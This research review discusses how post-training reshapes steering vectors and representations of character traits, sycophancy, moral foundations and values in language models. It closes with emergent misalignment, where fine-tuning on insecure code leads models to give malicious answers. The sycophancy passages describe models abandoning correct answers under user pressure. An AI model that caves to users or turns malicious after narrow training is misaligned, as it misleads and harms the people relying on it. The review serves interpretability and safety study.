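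An early vector can still steer a model even when it fails as a probe. Suppose evil and harmless texts lie 2 apart along the trait direction with a scatter of 0.5, so their separability (distance divided by scatter) is 4. If activations scatter by 3 along the off-target part of the early vector, the two groups might lie only 0.6 apart along that vector, with a scatter of about 2.9. Separability then falls to 0.2, which makes the probe nearly useless, although adding the vector would still steer the model.

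A high cosine is therefore good evidence that two directions are the same, but a low one doesn't rule out useful overlap. If steering with the old direction still works in the new model, the direction overlaps, perhaps only slightly, with something that model uses. If a probe transfers, the information still varies along the old direction, but the model may not use it. The truthfulness direction in Llama 3.1 8B passed all three tests, so it is a much clearer case of survival than any of these four traits.

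*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* seems to provide a partial counterexample to trait directions surviving post-training. In four of five model families, it reports cosines of only 0.04 to 0.10 between base and post-trained directions for following misleading cues. Even 0.04 indicates some relation, because each direction joins the activations of all layers into one list of more than 100,000 numbers, and random directions of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

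The low values could also result from how the prompts were grouped, rather than from new directions. Base models rarely followed the cues, so the researchers grouped the prompts by whether the post-trained model had followed them, and calculated the base direction from the same two groups. A base model may have its own direction for following cues that becomes active on different questions, which this grouping would miss.

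### The effect of each stage

Comparing the steering effects after SFT, DPO and RLVR can show which stage matters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured these effects with vectors extracted from each model and with the last base vector.

| Trait | Source of vector | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Same model | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Evil | Base model | 16.5 | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
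| Sycophantic | Same model | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Sycophantic | Base model | 16.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impolite | Same model | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Impolite | Base model | 38.1 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Humorous | Same model | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| Humorous | Base model | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

When each model is tested with its own vectors, SFT lowers the effect only for impoliteness. DPO then lowers it for evil, sycophancy and humour, and RLVR adds little. The researchers suggest that SFT examples directly contradict the impolite trait because they are polite, while the model first learns to avoid harmful content from the preference pairs used in DPO. They conclude that post-training suppresses traits mainly during DPO.

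The comparison between the base model and the SFT model is the least reliable, because the prompt format and steering strength change along with the weights. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the rise in three traits at SFT to those traits being easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. The SFT model also retains the effects of the Think model's earlier SFT.

The apparent loss of impoliteness at SFT depends heavily on which vector is used to steer the model. The SFT model's own vector raises impoliteness by only 2.5 points, while the base model's vector raises it by 20. The base vector was applied at a later layer and with greater strength, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the SFT model can be rude when steered along a direction from pretraining. Its own vector may have been poor because a model trained on polite answers produces few good examples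 of rudeness.

The effect of DPO is easier to interpret, because the format, layer and strength stay the same from SFT onwards. DPO roughly halves the effect of steering with the base vectors for evil, impoliteness and humour, but lowers it only from 9.8 to 7.7 for sycophancy. Harmful content can't fully explain the drop if humour falls as much as evil. DPO may make this model harder to steer in general, perhaps for the same reason that it makes the model's answers less varied. Steering towards a trait that the preference data neither reward nor penalize would help to test this.

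Small differences in the table probably mean little. In Apertus, the last sycophancy vector raised the score by 11.6 points in the checkpoint it came from and by 26.3 in the final base model. These two measurements should nearly agree, but they differ by 14.7 points. The changes from DPO to RLVR are much smaller than that, all six points or less.

### Harder to steer or less expressed

A steering effect can shrink after training because the model has become harder to steer or because it already shows the trait more often. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer 12% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of −2, and steering adds 3 to the log-odds. The rate rises to 73%, an effect of 61 points. If training halves the model's sensitivity to steering, the same intervention adds only 1.5 and the effect falls to 26 points. If training instead raises the default rate to 73%, steering still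 adds 3 but raises the rate only to 98%, a nearly identical effect of 25 points.

Something like this may have happened in OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7B Instruct model after each stage. The test used 1,000 factual questions that the model had answered correctly, after which the user objected in one of 11 ways of varying force. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate remained stable through RLVR. Between SFT and DPO, the effect of steering with the model's own sycophancy vector fell from 41.5 to 26.1 points.

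The two findings would be consistent if steering brought both models to the same score. For example, if both scored 60 when steered, unsteered scores of 18 after SFT and 34 after DPO would give effects of 42 and 26. The studies also define sycophancy differently. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scored the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which is broader than abandoning a correct answer. Either way, the smaller steering effect after DPO is not evidence that DPO made the model less sycophantic.

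### Sycophancy before and after post-training

A user can state a wrong answer along with the question, or object after the model answers. Models may respond to these two situations through different mechanisms, which would help explain why some researchers find sycophancy in base models and others don't.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compares the attention heads that carry an answer stated in the prompt in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran each question with and without a wrong answer in the prompt, then copied one head's output from the run without the wrong answer into the run with it. They measured how far this restored the model's preference for the right answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The ten strongest of these heads in the post-trained model averaged 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in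 the base model. Seven of the ten were also among the ten strongest in the base model.

The increase probably overstates how much post-training changed this group of heads. Choosing the ten strongest heads after post-training favours those whose influence happened to grow, and a regression over all the early heads gives a slope of only 1.33. Influence is also measured as a share of the total shift that the wrong answer causes. If that total stayed the same, post-training may have concentrated the influence in fewer heads without making the model more responsive overall.

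The base model also received a bare assertion, such as "The answer is (B)", instead of a user's opinion, because a base model has no fixed representation of who the user is. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can adopt an answer asserted in the text. This ability is useful for predicting text in general and need not involve pleasing anyone.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, varied who made the claim. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions, adding sentences that attributed an answer to a professor, a stranger, the user or someone who is almost always wrong. For each claim, they measured

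lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(claimed answer)

before and after adding the sentence. The fall in the lead is the push. A claim changes the answer to the claimed one only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Base models already weighed claims by speaker. Yao and colleagues selected ten comparisons, such as whether a professor has more influence than an unreliable stranger, and checked them in every model family on four datasets. Base and post-trained models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement, and sometimes as much. In base models, a professor's statement or the user's opinion shifted the log-odds by only about one unit more than a mention did. Post-training raised this difference to between two and four units in three families but left it roughly unchanged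 in Llama 3.1. This makes it more plausible that the larger head effects in Llama reflect a concentration of influence.

Post-training also made models' answers harder to change, multiplying the typical lead of the chosen answer by between two and twenty. A claim can therefore influence a post-trained model more than its base model without changing the answer. For example, a claim that shifts a base model by 2 changes its answer if the lead is 1, but the same claim could shift the post-trained model by 3 and leave its answer unchanged if the lead is 5.

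*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found the same pattern in 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Post-training improved resistance to false claims mainly by increasing the true answer's lead. It usually made large models more resistant but could make small ones less so. Models changed 55% of their answers when a false answer came from an expert, and 21% when it was attributed to the majority. They changed fewer than 1% when users only described themselves, for instance as a professor, and endorsed no answer.

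*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* reports that four of its five base models rarely followed misleading cues, whereas Yao and colleagues found that base models changed their answers more often than post-trained ones when a speaker's claim came with the question. The type of cue explains part of the disagreement, as most cues in the first study were irrelevant facts, misleading worked examples or a fake earlier answer rather than claims by a speaker. Only one, a user's suggested answer, resembled the claims Yao and colleagues used, and it was also the only cue that left a clear trace in the base models' activations. It is still unclear why the base models so rarely acted on it.

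When the user objected to an answer by writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers. They gave up at most 20% of answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of their firmest ones. The final post-trained models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

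Naming an alternative was even more effective. Post-trained models followed the sentence "I think the answer is B" in 12% to 52% of cases when it came before the question, and in 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to the model's answer. OLMo-2, Mistral and Llama now gave up firm answers almost as often as less firm ones, which Yao and colleagues interpret as compliance rather than a response to evidence. The post-trained Qwen 2.5 was an exception and kept its firmest answers more often than its base model did.

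The experiments on attention heads support a distinction between the two kinds of pressure. Only four of the ten strongest heads for stated answers were also among the ten strongest for "Are you sure?". Several of the heads specific to the objection encoded the model's original answer and seemed to suppress it. The comparison with the base model did not include objections, so post-training may have created this mechanism, or the model may have started using one the base model already had, since pretraining texts contain many people who apologize and back down.

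### Why the decisive stage varies

Studies disagree about which stage makes models give in to misleading cues or objections. In OLMo-2, the rate at which misleading cues changed correct answers rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, and it kept growing at each later stage. The directions after SFT already had a cosine of 0.83 with the final ones. Yao and colleagues also found that SFT made Tülu 3 give in to objections, but DPO then reduced this. In OLMo 3, the main increase came with DPO.

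Blank and colleagues trace the increase in how often OLMo 3 gives in to objections to the models that wrote its preference data. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. After DPO on only these pairs, the model gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers, it gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 12% after SFT. Both runs used the same prompts, answers and training method, so the training stage alone doesn't determine the size or direction of the change.

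The DPO loss depends only on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. If model C wrote every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)], which reflects every difference in how the two models answer. Blank and colleagues approximated the part due to sycophancy by log(s_C/s_R), where s is the rate at which each model gives in to the user. Across 15 pairs of models, this approximation accounted for 76% of the variance in how often the trained model gave in. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters as well as the chosen answers.

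The same explanation fits Tülu 3, whose preference data come from a larger mix of models. Its sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage, but sycophancy more than doubled when the researchers replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models. *Value Drifts* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the stances models take on contested questions. It reports that SFT sets these stances and that preference training on widely used datasets barely moves them, because the chosen and rejected answers express similar values. With synthetic pairs that differed more, preference training could override what SFT had taught. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found no clear pattern in how DPO and RLVR changed habits that Tülu 3 had picked up during SFT. Some grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally didn't disappear.

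Developers would have had trouble spotting the problem in OLMo 3's preference data by reading the examples. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples contain a factual correction by the user, and the model doesn't wrongly give in to any of these corrections. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a probe had linked to sycophancy had only a weak effect, which suggests that the difference between the two writers is present throughout the dataset.

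## Whether post-training sharpens or blurs moral distinctions

A language model can distinguish good acts from bad ones, and one kind of wrongdoing, such as cruelty, from another, such as cheating. Post-training could sharpen or blur either distinction. The selection view predicts that both distinctions already exist in the base model and that post-training mainly changes their strength, as it seems to do with several character traits.

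### Five moral foundations in seven pairs of models

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop, sorts moral concerns into Care (suffering and kindness), Fairness (justice and cheating), Loyalty (standing by one's group), Authority (respect for legitimate leaders and traditions), and Sanctity (purity and disgust). Care and Fairness form the Individualizing cluster, which protects individuals, and the other three form the Binding cluster, which holds groups together. A rival theory reduces all moral judgment to perceived harm.

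Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five foundations in seven base models and their post-trained versions. The models were Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3-30B and Mistral 7B. They started with a published set of one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. They then used a language model to write more scenes in the same style, until each foundation had a little over 200. Another set showed people breaking social conventions without doing anything immoral.

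The researchers computed the foundation vectors the same way as persona vectors. For each foundation, they subtracted the mean last-token activation on the social-norm scenes from the mean on that foundation's scenes. Because both sets of scenes describe someone breaking a rule, the Care vector should capture what separates cruelty from bad manners, rather than disapproval in general. They computed a separate vector for each model, foundation and layer.

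The researchers tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They kept only posts with a single, confident label and projected the activation at each post's last token onto each vector. If the Care vector represents care in general, Care posts should score higher on it than posts without moral content. This test is demanding because Reddit arguments are written very differently from tidy one-sentence scenes.

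To measure the separability of the two groups, Yu and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. If both groups contain n posts, one can sort each group by score and pair the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The distance is the average gap within the pairs:

W = (1/n) · Σ |a_i − b_i|

The standardized distance divides W by the typical scatter within the groups:

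W̃ = W / σ, where σ² = [(n_A − 1) · s_A² + (n_B − 1) · s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2)

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two groups. If three Care posts score 2, 4 and 6 and three other posts score 1, 3 and 5, the gap between each pair of scores, taken in order, is 1 and both standard deviations are 2, so the standardized distance is 0.5. Doubling the length of all activations would double both W and σ, so the standardized distance doesn't favour models with long activations. The distance also grows when two groups have the same mean but different spreads, but this hardly affects the results, because a measure that uses only the means ranked the cases almost identically.

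### What the base models already separate

The posts were separable in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, with standardized distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest single distance, for Sanctity, and the highest average, 0.59. Across models, Authority was the easiest foundation to separate (median 0.39) and Loyalty the hardest (0.24). The vectors came from scenes and the labels from human readers of other texts, so the base models must represent something the two have in common.

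The distances are modest, although Yu and colleagues call the foundations highly separable. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.71 means that a random Sanctity post outscores a random post from the other group about 69% of the time. A distance of 0.16 means 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The choice of layer also inflates the weakest results. For each case, the researchers reported the layer with the largest distance among those where the moral posts scored higher. With dozens of layers to choose from, even a useless vector would usually produce a small positive value. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would show how large a distance can arise by chance.

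*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which studied only base models, provides independent evidence for an origin in pretraining. It trained one probe per moral foundation, with liberty as a sixth, to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones. In OLMo-2 1B, the probes performed at chance before pretraining. By step 5,000, their accuracy had reached 97%, and the average cosine between the six directions had risen from 0.06 to 0.34. Over the next 31,000 steps, the cosine fell slowly to 0.29 while accuracy stayed level. Pretraining itself therefore seems to form a shared moral component early and then make the foundations somewhat more distinct.

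Six directions for unrelated concepts, such as tense and topic, had an average cosine of 0.013, compared with about 0.26 for the moral ones in the fully trained model. Reblitz-Richardson notes that moral sentences also tend to be emotional but did not run a control for emotion, so the shared component may represent something broader than morality.

### Opposite changes in different model families

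Post-training moved the models in different directions. The table shows the change in standardized distance at the layer where the base model did best, and the share of layers where the vector pointed the wrong way.

| Model | Change in separability | Reversed layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care up by 0.35 | 33% before, 4% after |
| Llama 3.1 70B | At most 0.14 for any foundation | 25% before, 3% after |
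| Mistral 7B | Sanctity up by 0.25 | Little change |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All five down, by 0.09 to 0.34 | None before or after |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Qwen3-30B | Small, mostly down | Little change |

An increase of 0.35 is large when the base values run from 0.16 to 0.71. The increases are also more trustworthy than the decreases, because measuring at the base model's best layer favors the base model. If post-training only moves the clearest separation to another layer, the result looks like a decrease. That probably doesn't explain all of the decline in Qwen2.5-7B, since even at their own best layers, the post-trained Qwen2.5 models typically peaked at or below their base models' peaks. The smallest changes depend on the measure. When Yu and colleagues used the AUC instead, five of the 35 changes had the opposite sign.

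The direction-reversal rate is the share of layers where the median moral post scores below the median post of the comparison group, averaged over the five foundations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a fall from 33% to 4% means that about 53 of its 160 combinations of layer and foundation were reversed before post-training and about six afterwards. The researchers read this as a commitment to a consistent moral polarity. A more cautious reading is that vectors from the scenes now carry over to Reddit posts at more layers. A layer can be reversed without encoding cruelty as kindness, because it may encode something else that distinguishes the scenes, such as who is watching whom, and that happens to be less common in the moral posts.

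Reversals and separability can also change independently. Qwen2.5-7B had no reversed layers in either version, but its separability fell for every foundation. Llama 3.1 70B lost most of its reversals while separability at the best layers hardly changed.

A model can separate some moral foundations much more clearly than others. Yu and colleagues also measured the distance between each pair of foundations. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, Sanctity and Authority were 0.82 apart, but Loyalty and Authority were only 0.07 apart. Loyalty and Authority were close in all 14 models, so post-training can't be the main reason. But in the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Qwen3, Fairness was close to them too, with all three foundations within 0.29 of each other. The researchers suggest that training draws these foundations together by rewarding compliance. They didn't test this explanation,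 and the obvious way to do so would be to compare training stages.

This arrangement doesn't match the theory's two clusters. Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care in 12 of the 14 models, and Sanctity was far from the other Binding foundations in 12. Reblitz-Richardson didn't find the two clusters in base models either, but that test could not have reached the usual threshold for significance because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three.

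### Steering answers to a moral questionnaire

To find out whether the models use these distinctions, Yu and colleagues steered all 14 along the foundation vectors while the models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate statements from 1 to 5. The researchers computed each rating from the probabilities of the five options:

rating = 1 · p(1) + 2 · p(2) + 3 · p(3) + 4 · p(4) + 5 · p(5)

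They varied the push from −0.2 to 0.2 times the typical activation length and fitted a line to the change in rating. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings rose almost linearly with the push.

Post-training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive, but it made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral more responsive. In Llama, the slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42, so the strongest push shifted the rating by 0.28 points instead of 0.08. In Mistral, the slope rose from 0.13 to 2.62, and the shift grew from 0.03 to 0.52 points. This split between families resembles the one for separability, and the researchers take it as confirmation.

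The comparison is most direct for Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was steered at the layer where steering worked best. In the tests of general ability, that was layer 14 for Llama both before and after post-training, but it changed from layer 31 to layer 11 for Mistral and from layer 18 to layer 3 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the change in these two models may therefore come from comparing different layers.

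Post-training may also have made the Qwen models put more of their probability on a single answer, which would flatten their response to any steering. This may have happened when the researchers steered the models from Authority towards Care and asked them to place their own politics on a seven-point scale. The slopes were between −0.59 and −0.68 in the three Qwen2.5 base models, a shift to the liberal side, and zero to three decimal places in all three post-trained versions. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option would behave this way. Changes in log-odds would show whether that is the reason.

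In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, steering by the same absolute amount moved the Care score almost six times as far as the Authority score. When Yu and colleagues steered with the ten SAE latents closest to each vector, Authority and Loyalty responded more. They conclude that post-training hid these signals without erasing them, which would be a mild form of disconnection. However, latents chosen for their alignment with a vector can also represent other concepts that affect the questionnaire score.

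### Rewired, resized or created

Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires moral structure from pretraining rather than creating it. The separability of the base models is good evidence that post-training doesn't create this structure from nothing, but it isn't evidence that the post-trained model uses the same structure. The standardized distance could be 0.5 in both models even if the base model separated Care posts along (1, 0) and its post-trained version separated them along the orthogonal direction (0, 1).

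Yu and colleagues' results don't show whether post-training kept, rotated or replaced the foundation directions. A cosine between the two models' vectors, or a test of one model's vector in the other, would settle this, as it did for truthfulness, but they report neither. Their appendix compares the foundations with one another inside each model and repeats the analysis with other measures of separation, but always with vectors from the model under test.

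In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE latents closest to the foundation vectors fitted Fairness and Loyalty best, while in the post-trained version they fitted Care and Sanctity best. But different groups trained the two SAEs, on different texts and with different sparsity rules, so the shift may reflect those differences rather than post-training. Some labels are also doubtful. For example, one latent assigned to Authority in the post-trained model fires on job titles such as "assistant professor".

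*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines the internal circuits of seven pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models completed phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "justified", minus that of 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong".

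Each phrase had a better and a worse version that differed in one to three tokens. The researchers ran the worse version, replaced the output of one attention head with its output on the better version, and recorded the change in the score, e. They then expressed each head's effect as a share of the total:

share of head j = |e_j| / Σ |e_k|

The heads' shares in a base model and in its post-trained version correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. In Llama 3.2 1B, the shares for moral phrases and for phrases about other norms, such as manners, correlated at only 0.76. Changing the subject therefore altered the shares more than post-training did. This makes extensive rewiring unlikely, although a head can keep its share and still write its output along a new direction.

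Post-training did change the size of the heads' effects. Summed over all heads, the effects fell by almost half in Llama 3.2 1B (48%) and Qwen2.5-3B (46%), by a third in Llama 3.2 3B and by 13% in Gemma 2B. They mostly changed less in the three larger models, falling by 14% in Llama 3.1 8B and growing by 13% in Qwen2.5-7B and 20% in Qwen2.5-14B. Only these three models also appear in the steering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B became easier to steer while its heads' effects shrank, and the two larger Qwen models became harder to steer while theirs grew.

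The studies measured different things, so their results could both be right. The foundation vectors separate kinds of moral concern, whereas Liga and colleagues measured the verdict on an act. Liga and colleagues also gave the post-trained models plain text without the chat template, and a model trained for conversation may assign less probability to words such as "justified" in plain text, regardless of how it represents the act. But the disagreement counts against any general claim that post-training strengthens morality in Llama and weakens it in Qwen.

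### Moral judgment or judgment in general

The heads that Liga and colleagues found are not specific to morality. To test whether they were, the researchers wrote new pairs of phrases about morality, prudence, manners, taste and the quality of evidence, along with descriptions that don't concern anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators largely agreed. Ten heads had been found using moral phrases, and the researchers compared the share of the effect these heads carried for moral pairs with the share they carried for pairs about other norms.

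Removing the ten heads reduced the preference for the better act by a fifth to a quarter, on both moral and non-moral pairs. The ratio of the two reductions was 1.00 across the 14 models when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. The same heads therefore help to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. This was true before and after post-training, so post-training had not built a separate moral circuit in any of these models.

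The models could still identify which kind of norm was at stake. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", each model gave the annotators' category the highest probability in 81% to 92% of cases. But this distinction had little effect on the models' moral judgments. Removing the direction for moral words, or swapping it for that of another norm, lowered the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight smallest models. Post-training could therefore considerably blur the distinction between cruelty and bad manners without changing what a model calls wrong.

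Their analysis of sparse dictionaries gives another reason to be careful with latents that look moral. In one dictionary for Llama 3.2 1B, 91 latents distinguished moral phrases from neutral ones, with an average activation of 0.150 on moral phrases and 0.001 on neutral ones. These latents were mostly responding to the word "morally". Their average activation rose to 0.096 when the neutral phrases ended in "morally" and fell to 0.007 when the moral phrases ended in "typically" instead.

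### Schwartz's circle of values

Moral Foundations Theory gives little indication of how close any two foundations should be, so it is hard to tell whether a model's arrangement of them is right. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a more specific theory, which places human values around a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring for friends and concern for all people, tend to be compatible, while opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict.

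Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether the directions for 20 such values form this circle inside a model. Neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart, so for two values k steps apart the theory predicts a similarity of

T = cos(k · 18°)

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 at five steps and −1 for opposites. The researchers built about 26,000 sets of a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that doesn't. From these they computed a direction for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 directions, and measured the cosine between every pair. The fit to the circle is the rank correlation between these 190 cosines and the predicted similarities.

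They compared seven ways of finding the directions in Qwen3.5-9B, the only model they tested both before and after post-training. The table shows three of these, along with the activations of the unsteered model. The difference of means is computed in basically the same way as a persona vector. The sparse method finds the direction among the latents of an SAE. The optimized direction comes from adjusting a vector until the model prefers the answer that expresses the value.

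| Source of the directions | Fit, base model | Fit, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse method | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Optimized direction | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The fit fell for every method. For the difference of means, the drop is about as large as the gap between the 9B base model and the 0.8B base model of the same family, which scored 0.25. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The 190 cosines come from only 20 directions, so they aren't independent, and the paper's very small p-values overstate the evidence. The result also comes from only one pair of models. Other families may behave differently, and the foundations give some reason to expect that they would.

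The poorer fit to the circle must come from a change in how the values are arranged, which is different from blurring. The researchers scaled every direction to length one, so uniformly shrinking all the differences between values, like the compression in the toy example, would leave the fit unchanged. With the sparse method, the coarse arrangement survived post-training. The average cosine between values of the same family exceeded that between opposing values by 0.395 in the base model and by 0.393 in the post-trained one. With the difference of means, this gap shrank from 0.388 to 0.260. The post-trained model may thus keep the main oppositions but order the values in between less as people do.

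How closely the directions fit the circle depends heavily on the method. In the base model, the optimized directions raised the choice of the intended answers by 9.6 percentage points, almost as much as the sparse method's 10.0, yet they barely reflected the circle. A vector can evidently produce the intended answers without pointing along the model's own representation of the value. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards one value with directions that fitted the circle, the model also chose neighbouring values more often and opposing ones less often. They tested this only in base models, so it is unknown whether the poorer fit after post-training makes such side effects less predictable.

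They also used the revised, six-foundation version of Moral Foundations Theory and found that directions from the same cluster, Individualizing or Binding, were more similar to each other than directions from different clusters. This seems to contradict the two studies that failed to find the clusters. But six of the seven within-cluster pairs are Binding pairs, so most of the result could come from similarity between foundations such as Loyalty and Authority.

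### Values by default and values on request

A chatbot may praise tradition because the user's question invites it or because a system prompt tells it to value tradition. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* whether models use the same directions in both cases. Their main experiments used only post-trained models, mostly Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B.

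The models answered about 26,000 real user queries, once without a system prompt and once with an instruction to prioritize one of ten Schwartz values. A second language model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each value, the researchers then took the mean activation on answers that expressed it and subtracted the mean on answers that didn't, separately for the default and prompted answers.

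The default and prompted vectors for the same value had positive cosines, and both steered the model. On a six-point values questionnaire in English, the default vectors of Qwen2.5-7B raised the target value by 1.86 points on average and the prompted vectors by 2.44. Han and colleagues then removed from each vector its projection onto the other. After this, the default vectors raised the score by only 0.23, while the prompted vectors still raised it by 1.31. The prompted vector therefore contains most of what makes the default vector effective, but not the other way round. Removing the overlap also shortens a vector, which may explain part of the loss.

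To describe what the two vectors have in common, the researchers computed a shared axis that runs roughly between them. The existence of this axis proves little, because any two vectors with a positive cosine have one. If both have length one and a cosine of only 0.2, the shared axis still has a cosine of 0.77 with each. The pattern among the ten shared axes is better evidence. It resembled Schwartz's circle, while the pattern among the axes for the differences between default and prompted vectors did not. Post-trained models therefore retain a recognizable circle, even though the fit was weaker in the post-trained Qwen3.5.

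The unshared parts had different effects. Steering with default vectors produced more varied wording, and the neurons specific to them responded to situations where a value tends to come up, such as personal projects and setbacks for achievement. One reason may be that, without a system prompt, answers that express achievement probably come mostly from questions about work and study, so the default vector would pick up the topic along with the value.

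The extra part of the prompted vectors was similar across all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476. It also made the models follow instructions unrelated to values, such as marking gender in a translation. Han and colleagues conclude that it represents compliance with prompts. If so, a persona vector obtained by instructing a post-trained model to be rude may combine rudeness with obedience, which would lower its cosine with a vector from a base model's story about a rude character.

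In the only experiment with a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, this compliance component also had an effect. The researchers did not test whether default and prompted values overlap before post-training, so the shared axes could come from pretraining or have formed later.

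## Whether suppressed traits return under harmful fine-tuning

Post-training makes cruelty and reckless advice rare in an assistant's answers, but further training can bring them back, even on one narrow subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a post-trained model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't be the cause.

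In most studies, a language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but at least about 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge or threshold is used on the same answers. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

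### Erosion and amplification

One explanation is that the harmful training erodes the effects of post-training, so the model falls back towards its base state. The other, which is also part of the persona selection model, is that the training amplifies a bad character the model learned in pretraining. Strengthening this character makes the bad answers in the training data more probable, but it also brings out the character's other traits.

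In both explanations, the bad behaviour comes from pretraining, so the model's answers hardly distinguish them, but its activations can. Suppose one number measures how far a model has moved from the base model towards the post-trained model, and a second measures how active a malicious character is. The base model is at (0, 0) and the post-trained model at (4, 0). Harmful fine-tuning might move the post-trained model to (1, 0) if it erodes post-training, or to (4, 3) if it amplifies the malicious character.

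Training could also change both numbers, moving the model to (1, 0.4). The shift is then (−3, 0.4), which has a cosine of −0.99 with the first axis and only 0.13 with the second. If the malicious answers depend only on the second number, the small change in that number explains all of them. Other changes are possible, such as the loss of persona dimensions that Costa and Vicente found.

### Evidence for a return to the base model

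Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the alignment produced by post-training. The study compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the post-trained model, and the post-trained model after fine-tuning on insecure code. The base and insecure-code versions assigned similar probabilities to an answer in which the assistant expresses a violent wish, and both probabilities were much higher than the post-trained model's.

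Giordani then computed a direction at each layer from the base model's mean activation on insecure code to the post-trained model's. Along this direction, the misaligned model stayed close to the post-trained model in the early layers and moved towards the base model in the deeper ones. Giordani considers this stronger evidence for erosion than the paper's earlier results. But a projection onto one line can't distinguish a return to the base model's activations from a move somewhere else. In the toy example, (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same first number. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on secure code, which would show how much of the shift comes from training on code in general.

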